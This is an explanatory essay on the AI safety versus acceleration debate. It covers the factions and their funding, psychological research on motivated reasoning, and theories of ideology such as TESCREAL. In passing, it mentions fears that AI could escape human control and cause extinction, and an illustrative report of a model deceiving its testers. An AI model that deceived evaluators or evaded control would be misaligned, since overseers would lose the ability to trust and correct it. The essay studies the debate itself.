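# Ideology and Motivated Reasoning in the Debate over AI Safety and AI Acceleration

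## The two camps, their claims and their accusations

The debate over AI safety and AI acceleration is about how fast companies should build more capable AI, and what will happen if they do. It mostly concerns two kinds of system that a handful of firms now sell. Large language models learn from large amounts of text, and agents use these models to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some people think later versions could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Others think this fear is overblown and that delay would mean forgoing cures and economic growth and losing the American lead over China, which is a constant worry in Washington.

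Fear of advanced AI predates today's AI products. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The debate became much more intense in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning and several chief executives called for a slowdown.

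The two camps argue about each other's motives as well as about AI. Each accuses the other of reasoning backward from money, status or ideology to a conclusion that suits it. Whether these accusations can be proved or disproved is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous, but people often confuse the two.

### Who is in the camps

Safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that companies or governments should slow or constrain its development. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo among them. Hinton helped pioneer the methods behind today's models. Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. Many safety advocates have ties to effective altruism, a movement that began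 with global poverty and now directs much of its money and attention to large-scale disasters, including those involving AI. Judging by his arguments, Dario Amodei also belongs in this camp, since he warns of catastrophe and wants the industry to slow down. Much of the quarrel is about the fact that he is also the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models in the world.

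Acceleration advocates argue that faster AI development does more good than harm and that most constraints on it are mistaken. Some come from effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), an online movement that treats rapid technological progress as the remedy for most human problems. Others belong to what Texas Public Radio calls the tech right, which adds the nationalist argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Its best-known figures include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, has become the most prominent businessman arguing against a slowdown. He fits the camp imperfectly, because he also says that safety worries are legitimate and that firms should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for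 ulterior reasons’*).

The AI industry is divided between the two camps, and people at two rival AI companies paid for much of both sides' campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, traced the funding of the political committees that fought over AI in those elections. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, the main committee on the acceleration side, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the main group on the safety side.

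### Who stands outside them

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring and policing tools, surveillance, poor treatment of workers, and the concentration of power in a few firms. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, is a well-known example. Some of these researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction, and several distrust both camps equally. The linguist Emily Bender complains in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists are too ready to believe people from the industry, whether boosters or doomers, and that they label the critics as sceptics or leave them out.

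Labour and populist critics care most about who controls the technology and who loses work to it. One of their election committees, Guardrails Alliance, takes money from teachers' and professors' unions and from employees of AI companies. On the right, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley have related worries. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists these as displaced workers, an unaccountable elite with vast power, and the effects on children and local communities. These critics have support among voters, and Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry.

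In September, Bannon appeared alongside Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, and both called for restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and a complete ban on supplying American AI technology to China. Neither man is a natural ally of Hinton, although both would slow AI down.

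The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption they think utopians and dystopians share, that AI is something like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained tools. Their view is not a halfway position, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they argue that a middle ground between it and the view of *AI 2027* is hard to find.

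### Why "two camps" is a simplification

Gage counts six factions. Texas Public Radio divides the debate differently, for instance by separating effective altruists, who mostly fund safety work, from the "safetyists" who do it and campaign for it. Using fewer categories can mislead. The tracker from which Gage takes her spending figures has only two, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", so it groups the unions' money with Anthropic's, although the unions' committee holds that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology.

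The clearest counterexample appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about, recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better AI systems). The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc; and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas that both movements grew from. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, told Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Dossier's hostile newsletter piece, *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, nonetheless attributed the whole statement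 to "a group of prominent AI doomers", a label that fits Soares but not Verdon.

Bristow and colleagues wrote about a related dispute, between AI ethics and research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but their warning about splitting into camps also applies to the debate over safety and acceleration. They list many questions that divide people in the field, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies hold undemocratic power, and whether freely downloadable models are a serious risk. A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor predictor of their answers to the rest. Once people sort themselves into two camps, they stereotype each other more easily and overlook mixed positions. Each camp also loses what political scientists call surprising validators, people who can make one group's view credible to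 the other.

The two labels remain useful if they refer only to positions on AI catastrophe and the pace of AI development. Readers cannot infer from them who a person works for or how that person reasons.

### Three kinds of claim

The dispute involves at least three questions: how soon powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and what people would gain or lose from a faster or slower pace. Much of the confusion comes from treating these as one question.

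The two camps can make similar predictions about how soon AI will advance. In *AI #195*, written on the day of Anthropic's share sale, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer on the safety side, said that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but that they also might not. Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist mentioned above) is a former investment banker who defends the pro-AI position in public and once had "e/acc" in his online profile. He told Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that he expects recursive self-improvement within a year.

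The two camps disagree about how dangerous AI is. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Huang told CBS that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. The figures cover different periods, so they conflict less directly than headlines suggest. According to Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, Huang has also called the idea that humanity would be gone in a decade "completely false", but someone who puts the risk at 15 per cent also expects humanity to be here in ten years. The main disagreement is over whether the chance is large enough to act on.

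The remaining claims concern speed. Amodei says that companies need more time to put safety precautions in place, which slowing down would give them. Huang's recent case against constraints is about chips. In Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he argues that if Washington restricts American suppliers, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to build scale and rival standards. He grants in the same remarks that national security must set limits on what Nvidia sells. Amodei's claim depends on whether firms would use the time well, and Huang's depends on how fast Chinese firms would catch up. Neither follows from a probability of extinction.

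People combine the answers in ways that the two-camp picture does not predict. Prakash Narayanan agrees with his safety-minded opponent Liron Shapira about how fast the technology is moving and gives a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, yet he puts the probability of doom at "literally zero". He reasons that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) may already exist, but in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* he puts the risk of extinction on a par with the chance that aliens land tomorrow.

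This matters for the accusations because an interest can bear on one claim without bearing on the others. Any company raising money for AI gains if investors believe that powerful systems are close, whichever camp its chief executive belongs to. A chip-maker also gains if investors believe the systems are harmless. The accusation that somebody's money explains "their view on AI" is therefore too vague to check.

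### Inquiry, advocacy, motivated reasoning, conflict of interest, lying

People use these words loosely in the debate, often as if each implied the next.

A person engaged in inquiry wants the answer, whatever it turns out to be, and reports the evidence against it, while an advocate already has an answer and tries to persuade others of it. Advocacy is not shameful, and it may rest on years of honest inquiry. The same organization often does both. The Center for AI Safety's website, for example, lists "research, field-building, and advocacy" among its work. Problems arise when readers cannot tell whether they are reading inquiry or advocacy.

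Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than a wish to be accurate. A conflict of interest lies in a person's situation rather than their thinking. It exists when they stand to gain or lose something that could interfere with the judgement others rely on them for. Anthropic's share sale created several hundred such conflicts. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each, and says that some Trump administration officials have grown much richer partly through AI investments. If correct, these claims are reasons to examine what these people say more closely, but they don't show that any of them has reasoned badly.

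Lying means asserting what one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. Motivated reasoners usually are not lying, because they have persuaded themselves first. Proof that they are sincere therefore does not show that their claims are well founded. Prospect's essayist thinks that technology companies cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If that is right, their warnings are sincere but badly founded.

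Sincere people can also reason badly when they have nothing to gain. A retired teacher with no shares and no career at stake can read one newsletter for three years, believe every word and be wrong about nearly all of it. People with a financial interest can also be right. If the world still exists in 2031, Huang's statement about 2030 will have been correct about the outcome, whatever Nvidia earned, though survival alone would not justify the certainty of his "0%". An Anthropic employee with $100 million in shares who reports a dangerous flaw in a model may likewise be correct.

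Another accusation is hypocrisy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of uncontrollable self-improving systems but boast to investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Even if he is right, someone could consistently believe both statements, since a dangerous technology can also be lucrative. They might also think that somebody will build it anyway and that it had better be them. Tegmark's charge, if true, is a serious criticism of the company's conduct, but it gives no reason to think the warning is false, and Tegmark himself believes it.

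### The accusations

Stripped of adjectives, the main charges are these.

- Safety advocates frighten the public so that governments will write rules that shut out their competitors.
- Safety advocates take their conclusions from effective altruism, a closed worldview, and present them as science.
- Safety advocates want authority over the technology for themselves and their friends.
- Acceleration advocates wave the danger away because they sell the chips, own the shares or need the boom to continue.
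- Acceleration advocates treat technological progress as good in itself, so that no evidence of harm can move them.

The first two accusations often appear together. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accuses Anthropic in one paragraph of pushing restrictions that would hurt its rivals and of wrapping its ambitions in a "bizarre" ideology. These explanations differ because a true believer would keep warning even when the warnings cost him money, while a cynic would stop.

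Accusers seldom say what they observed that points to a motive. Huang said on CBS that people who build AI and predict disaster make no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". His only evidence for that inference was his own puzzlement. He then said that he did not know their motives, but suggested that they want relief from existing laws. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, proposes a more systematic approach, decoding motives from vocabulary. In his account, one faction speaks of safety, another of ethics, and others of security or economics. Vocabulary is a fair guide to whom a person associates with but a much weaker guide to why that person holds a belief, because people pick up the words of their field whether they reason well or badly.

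Both sides sometimes cite the same fact. The most extreme alarm often comes from the people who build AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that some take this as proof that the danger is real, while others take it as proof that the builders want an excuse to slow a ruinously expensive race. Because the fact fits both explanations equally well, it is not evidence for one over the other.

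Each accusation involves three claims: that someone has an interest or an ideology, that it shaped what they believe, and that their belief goes further than the evidence as a result. Share registers and membership lists can establish the first claim but not the other two, which are the ones that would make the accusation worth hearing. What would anyone have to observe to show that any of these accusations is true?

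## What motivated reasoning is and how it can be shown

Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how to show that a person's wishes shaped their beliefs. By the 1970s, many experiments had shown people reaching flattering conclusions, for instance by taking credit for their successes and blaming their failures on something else. Critics replied that this didn't prove anything about motives, because people's existing beliefs could explain every such result. A student who usually does well, for example, has good grounds to blame a bad mark on an unfair exam, whether or not she wants to feel clever.

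Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, thought the dispute had continued partly because researchers had neglected to ask how wishes affect a person's reasoning. Psychologists who study the subject still tend to start from her answer.

### Wanting a conclusion and being able to defend it

Kunda calls the wish to be right an accuracy goal and the wish for a particular answer a directional goal. People often have both at once. In one experiment she reviews, subjects watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They wanted to know what their date was like, and they paid closer attention to that person and remembered more about them. They also wanted their date to be nice, and they liked that person better.

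Accuracy goals make people work harder. In a mock murder trial, subjects who expect to have to justify their verdict give less undue weight to the evidence they see first. This works only if they are told before they see the evidence. Subjects told afterward, just before they give their verdict, do no better than those who are never told. Extra effort also does little for people who have no better method to apply, and it can do harm. In another experiment, people who expected to have to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant details.

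People with directional goals want to reach a particular conclusion, but they still can't believe whatever they like. In Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they succeed. She and her colleagues led some people to think that extraversion brings academic success and others to think that introversion does. Both groups shifted their descriptions of themselves towards the trait that sounded useful, but extraverts who had heard introversion praised still described themselves as extraverts, just milder ones. When asked for memories, the people who had reason to want to be introverted came up with introverted memories first, and with more of them. They had memories of both kinds, and their wish to be introverted affected which ones they recalled.

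A wish can lead to selective search, but it can also affect how hard a person checks a piece of evidence and when they stop checking. Imagine an analyst with a large holding in Nvidia who reads that an AI model deceived its testers. She goes through the methods, finds that the testers had practically invited the deception, and puts the report aside. The next day she reads that another model behaved well, and doesn't check the methods. Her objections to the first report may all be correct. Her mistake was not checking the second report, and nobody will find it by examining the objections she published. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski described a similar process, which he called freezing, in which people with different goals follow much the same line of reasoning but stop at different points. Kunda agrees that this happens, and adds that a goal can also lead people to reason from different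 beliefs and rules.

People who reason this way feel objective. They don't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it to be true. Under Kunda's theory, we would therefore expect a careful essay from the head of an AI company whether or not he is biased.

The need to justify a belief also limits motivated reasoning. People often accept a strong argument even when they would rather not believe its conclusion. Motivated reasoning should therefore have the most influence where evidence is scarce or hard to interpret. The evidence for forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet is both scarce and hard to interpret.

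### Identity and the skin-cream experiment

People can want to keep their friends as much as they want money. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies what he calls identity-protective cognition, the habit of fitting one's beliefs to those of the group one depends on. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that this often makes sense for the individual. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a citizen whose opinion the group rejects can lose the trust of friends and sometimes a job. They add that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty; Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

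Their argument fits an engineer whose friends all work on AI safety, or an anonymous e/acc enthusiast with a following to keep, better than it fits Dario Amodei or Jensen Huang. Amodei's and Huang's beliefs affect what their companies do, and they could lose a great deal if they are wrong.

In the spring of 2013, Kahan's team tested the idea by asking 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. Some saw results from a trial of a new skin cream, and others saw a comparison of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The tables were easy to misread. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 patients use the cream and 150 of them get better, while 100 patients go without it and 85 of them get better. Patients did better without the cream, because 85 per cent of them recovered, compared with 75 per cent of those who used it. But the cream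 seems to work if you compare the 150 users who recovered with the 50 who did not, or with the 85 patients who recovered without it. Kahan's team chose their numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for half the subjects, so that each table had two versions with opposite correct answers.

The problem was hard, and 59 per cent of people got it wrong. In the skin cream version, success depended on numeracy, which the team had measured with a set of word problems. About 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, and politics made no difference. In the handgun ban version, only 57 per cent of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. Liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that bans cut crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that bans raised it.

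The experiment is famous for finding that this partisan gap was wider among highly numerate people. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Kahan argues that numerate people did the full calculation only when a glance at the table suggested an answer they disliked. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to read the table correctly when it showed that bans raised crime, but only 3 points more likely when it showed that bans cut crime. For liberals, the differences were 32 points when the table showed that bans cut crime and 11 points when it showed that bans raised crime. The 3-point and 11-point differences were not statistically significant.

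Later researchers have confirmed only part of this. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews the follow-up studies. People still do worse on politically charged tables than on neutral ones, and better when the correct answer suits them. When Lind and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, 69 per cent read the table correctly when it agreed with their beliefs and 51 per cent when it did not. But most follow-up studies have not found the extra bias among numerate people. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and found the bias, but no wider gap among the highly numerate. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023), co-written by the Cornell researcher David Rand,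 also found no link between numeracy and bias. Gustafsson and colleagues point to one Swedish team's work as a possible exception.

So skill with numbers does not seem to protect people from this bias, but it probably doesn't make the bias worse either. Kahan's finding that it does make the bias worse has mostly not held up, so it is weak support for the argument that AI researchers must be especially biased because they are clever.

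Gustafsson and colleagues also ran their own experiments. They showed 974 British residents tables about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In a second experiment, printing the percentages in the table reduced it considerably. Kunda would predict this, since clear evidence leaves less room for a convenient justification. A more mundane explanation is that people who don't make the effort to calculate may simply fall back on their existing beliefs, which happen to match their politics.

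Kahan's own data give some support to the explanation that people misread evidence because of what they already assume, rather than what they wish were true. The team estimated that someone of average politics and average numeracy was about 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed bans raising crime than when it showed bans cutting crime. The team had not expected this, and suggested that many subjects of differing politics already assumed that a ban would not work. If an assumption can change an average person's answers that much, different assumptions among liberals and conservatives could account for some of the gap between them.

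### Why honest people can look biased

In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand revived an objection from the 1970s and applied it to the standard experiments on political bias. These experiments usually show people of both parties the same evidence and treat any difference in how they respond as a sign of bias. But Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs, so they should respond differently even without bias.

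A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An unbiased reasoner converts the prior into odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and a worrier puts it at 20 per cent, figures taken from a forecasting study of AI risk. Both read a report and agree that its likelihood ratio for catastrophe is three.

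| | Prior | Odds before | Odds after (× 3) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 0.0012 | 0.0036 | 0.36% |
| Worrier | 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |

The worrier and the sceptic began about 20 percentage points apart and ended more than 42 points apart. The worrier moved by 23 points and the sceptic by about a quarter of a point. Both followed the same rule without error, although to an onlooker the sceptic seems to have dismissed the report and the worrier seems to have panicked. The ratio of their odds did not change, with the worrier's odds about 208 times the sceptic's both before and after the report.

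Honest people can also disagree about whom to trust. Suppose a source that is right nine times out of ten, whether or not a catastrophe is coming, says that one is. The worrier should now think there is a 69 per cent chance that the source is right. The sceptic should think the chance is about 1 per cent, because the sceptic had put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, and even a fairly reliable source is wrong far more often than that. The sceptic will say that the source has made a mistake, and will probably look for it. From outside, this looks just like the uneven scrutiny of the analyst with the Nvidia shares.

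The calculation shows that we cannot infer that someone did not want to change her mind just because she did not change it. Motivated reasoning may still have shaped her prior, since either figure, 0.12 per cent or 20 per cent, could be the product of years of wishful thinking.

### An experiment with no evidence in it

Researchers can get around the problem by showing people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. If people still react in the direction they would like, their prior can't be the reason. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) describes such an experiment, which the economist Michael Thaler ran on Americans he had recruited online in June 2018.

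Thaler first asked each subject factual questions with numerical answers. In one, he told subjects that the American rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Subjects were to give the number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below, and better answers raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus. Suppose a Republican guesses 60. She then receives either a message that the answer is greater than 60 or a message that it is less than 60. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, but she doesn't know which. She must estimate the probability that it came from True News.

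Suppose a subject guesses 60, thinking the answer is equally likely to be above or below that number, and then receives the message "greater than". True News sends this message if the answer is above 60, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 60. Because she considers these equally likely, the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it. This holds for any guess, because Thaler bases each message on the subject's own guess.

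He writes the general case as a sum, using the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × motive

The last term is the bias. "Motive" is how much more attractive the message would be if it were true than if it were false, and φ is how much that attraction affects the person's judgment. An unbiased reasoner has a φ of zero. In most experiments, the likelihood ratio and the motive both affect people's judgments, and researchers struggle to separate them. Thaler's design makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1, so its logarithm is zero. If his subjects trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, only the last term can explain the difference.

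Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two parties. On nine political topics, they thought a message that suited their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than a message that didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics when each was tested alone, and it was larger among strong partisans than among moderates. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people's trust fell in between, which suggests that they trusted good news too much and bad news too little.

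Thaler asked half of the participants to guess again after reading the message, and they were more likely to follow a message when it suited their party. This suggests that they were not just expressing party loyalty, because someone who only wanted to state the party line would have done so in the first guess and would have no reason to move further.

They also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by about 6 points, but not on neutral ones. In this design, Fake News always pushes people further from the truth, in the direction of their original error. If wishes helped cause those errors, people will like the messages that make them worse. The result is therefore also evidence that wishes influenced people's starting beliefs, a possibility that the sceptic and the worrier left open.

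Thaler repeated the experiment a year later on new people, with his hypotheses registered in advance, and got the same main results. However, people might drift towards their party's view because they report a careless first guess and then think harder when the message appears. Thaler found that subjects spent almost the same time on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones, about 14.6 seconds against 14.8, so they probably didn't put more effort into one kind, but the drift could still have occurred. His design also can't distinguish a strong wish from a weak resistance to wishful thinking, because it measures only the combined effect of how strongly people wish something were true and how easily their wishes sway them.

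A researcher could already run the same test on the AI debate, using questions whose numerical answers can be looked up, such as how much electricity American data centres use or what share of programmers say that AI tools save them time. If safety advocates trusted the alarming messages more and acceleration advocates trusted the reassuring ones more, that would be evidence of motivated reasoning in each group. The test would not work for the probability of human extinction, because nobody can tell True News from Fake News on that question.

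### Intelligence and self-knowledge

Many people in this debate are clever, and some know the research on bias well, but neither seems to reduce motivated reasoning much. Numeracy did not reduce the bias in Kahan's experiment or, for the most part, in the replications. In Thaler's experiment, education made little difference to the size of the bias once he accounted for party. The bias also appeared in every round, so practice did not eliminate it.

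Thaler also asked half of his subjects what they would pay to receive a message. They offered about as much for messages on political topics as on neutral ones, and he takes this to mean that they did not expect to distort what they read. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to notice bias more readily in others than in oneself. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with greater cognitive ability showed it at least as strongly as others.

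In American politics, the evidence that bias mostly affects one side is weak. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found "little evidence" that conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals, as quoted by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study. Any claim that one camp in the AI debate is more biased than the other would also need to be tested.

### Judging one person from public statements

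Thaler's estimate of a 9-point effect rests on 7,902 judgements, and error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. For a single person who answered nine questions, the error would be roughly thirty times larger, or about 18 points, twice the size of the effect. Thaler could therefore be very confident that his subjects were biased on average without knowing whether any particular one was. People who accuse Huang or Amodei of motivated reasoning have far less evidence. They rely on speeches and interviews on subjects that the speaker chose, with no record of the speaker's prior and no agreed likelihood ratio.

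Most of the evidence that accusers offer for motivated reasoning also fits an honest reasoner. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of philosophers and students based at Boston University, accuse AI's leaders of believing their own hype and its critics in universities and the arts of grabbing at weak arguments because AI threatens their livelihoods. They say that this refutes none of the critics' arguments, which they go on to answer directly. But they also offer some evidence for the accusation. They observe that data centres had existed for decades, and that worry about their effect on the environment surged only once people disliked AI for other reasons. The timing suggests motivated reasoning, but it also fits people who had no strong feelings about AI and noticed that the industry was growing fast. The essay itself cites projections that the industry's environmental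 toll will double or triple within five years.

Better evidence would come from comparing how the same person treats similar evidence. Suppose a commentator dismisses an AI company's internal tests as marketing when they show dangerous abilities, then cites the same company's internal tests, done in the same way, when they show large gains in productivity. A low prior for danger could explain some of this difference. That explanation is weaker if the commentator's stated objection was that nobody outside the company had checked the results, because that objection applies equally to both sets of tests. One such inconsistency might be an oversight, but a dozen that mostly leaned the same way would be hard to explain without a directional goal. They still would not show whether the goal was money, friendship or a cause.

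## What makes a set of beliefs an ideology, and the argument that both camps share one

Motivated reasoning happens in an individual's mind, but an ideology belongs to a group, and people can adopt one without wanting to believe it. A student might join an AI safety reading group, trust the people who run it, and reason honestly from what they teach her. If their claims are poorly supported, and the group keeps repeating them because they bring in money or make members feel important, examining her motives would not reveal the problem.

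Several critics outside the two camps say that people who fear advanced AI and people who want it sooner hold the same ideology and disagree about one detail. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what "ideology" means.

### Outlook and error

In its neutral sense, an ideology is any outlook that a group shares, so liberals and Catholics each have one. In its critical sense, an ideology is a shared set of beliefs that is faulty as knowledge and that people hold or spread because of the interests or identity it serves. It is easy to show from a group's reading list that it has an ideology in the neutral sense. Writers on AI often show only this and then use the word as if they had also shown that the group is wrong.

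In *Ideology and Utopia*, published in German in 1929, the sociologist Karl Mannheim also distinguished between a particular and a total conception of ideology. A critic using the particular conception doubts certain statements by an opponent and attributes them to self-interest. The critic thinks the opponent is lying, or fooling himself, because the truth would hurt his interests, but both sides still agree on what would count as proof. A critic using the total conception doubts the opponent's whole way of thinking, including his concepts, and traces it to his place in society and history, regardless of what he personally stands to gain. The charge that Jensen Huang plays down the danger because he sells chips uses the particular conception, while the charge that people in Silicon Valley see every human problem as a shortage of intelligence uses the total conception.

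A critic needs evidence about Huang's interests and statements to support the accusation against him. To support the accusation against Silicon Valley, a critic needs to show a pattern across many people, including some with nothing to sell, and a contrast with people elsewhere who know the same facts.

Mannheim saw that the total conception also applies to whoever uses it, because that person has a social position too. He accepted this and proposed to study every outlook, including his own, in light of the social position it came from. Critics thought this made the word meaningless, since having an ideology is not a fault if everyone has one. Max Horkheimer, one of the Marxist-influenced philosophers of the Frankfurt School, wanted a narrower definition. *On the Falsity of Prevailing Ideas*, an essay on his early work, reads him as defining ideology by a specific function it performs in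 society.

### Three faults and the evidence for them

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the Cambridge philosopher Raymond Geuss sorted the ways of criticizing an ideology. As *Theories of Ideology* explains his scheme, a critic can object to how people form, spread and accept the beliefs, to the effects of accepting them, or to their origin. Geuss also insists, as *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) points out, that ideology critics object to beliefs for being false, not for being nasty. This distinction matters in the AI debate, where some people hope to upload their minds and settle other galaxies. Many readers find such plans repellent, but the beliefs behind them could still be true.

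| Fault | What the accuser has to show | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| As knowledge | A central belief is false or unsupported, or the group arrives at its beliefs in an unreliable way | The belief is strange or unpleasant |
| In function | The belief benefits some group, the benefit depends on the error, and the belief lasts because of the benefit | Somebody profits from the belief |
| In origin | People took up the belief for the sake of self-image or position, and otherwise would not have | The idea has disreputable ancestors |

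To support the functional charge that a belief lasts because it is useful, a critic needs to identify a mechanism, such as funders who pay only for the conclusion they want, or colleagues who stop inviting anyone who doubts it. Showing that someone benefits from the belief is not enough. Vaccine makers profit when people believe that measles is dangerous, but measles is dangerous, and people would believe it even if vaccines made no money.

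The philosopher Tommie Shelby, who developed his account to explain racism, combines the faults in one definition, which Sally Haslanger quotes and builds on. He defines an ideology as a widely held set of beliefs and unspoken judgements that misrepresents important facts about society and creates or sustains injustice "through this distortion". For example, employers who believe that one race is lazy may pay its members less and think the pay fair. If they corrected that mistake, they would lose their excuse for the low pay. The definition therefore excludes false beliefs that support no injustice and true beliefs that happen to suit the powerful.

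The definition doesn't mention why people adopt an ideology, but the philosopher César Cabezas thinks Shelby's account does address this. As he reads it, people tend to embrace an ideology because they want to think well of themselves or keep a dominant position, usually without knowing that this is why. Such a motive would help explain why a belief survives good arguments against it.

Shelby's test is harder to apply to the AI debate because it requires injustice, and the camps disagree about what a just outcome would be. But a false belief that benefits one group and harms everyone else is worth exposing even if people can't agree that the result is unjust.

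### The case that the camps share one outlook

The most ambitious critique of both camps as sharing one ideology comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings, and extropians and cosmists also want to upload minds and settle space. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to advance beyond human understanding. Rationalism is the community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to teach clearer thinking. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do.

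In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements share members and that newer ones grew out of older ones. They also expect technology to bring abundance and immortality and fill space with trillions of posthuman minds, and they see a superintelligent machine as the fastest way to get there. On this account, the two camps disagree only about whether the machine will harm its makers. Yudkowsky thinks an AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. Marc Andreessen, whose Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", thinks the probability of doom is very low and calls building AI a moral obligation.

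The movements also supplied money and people to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory), then co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later called for a pause. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but argues that this motive explains only part of the race.

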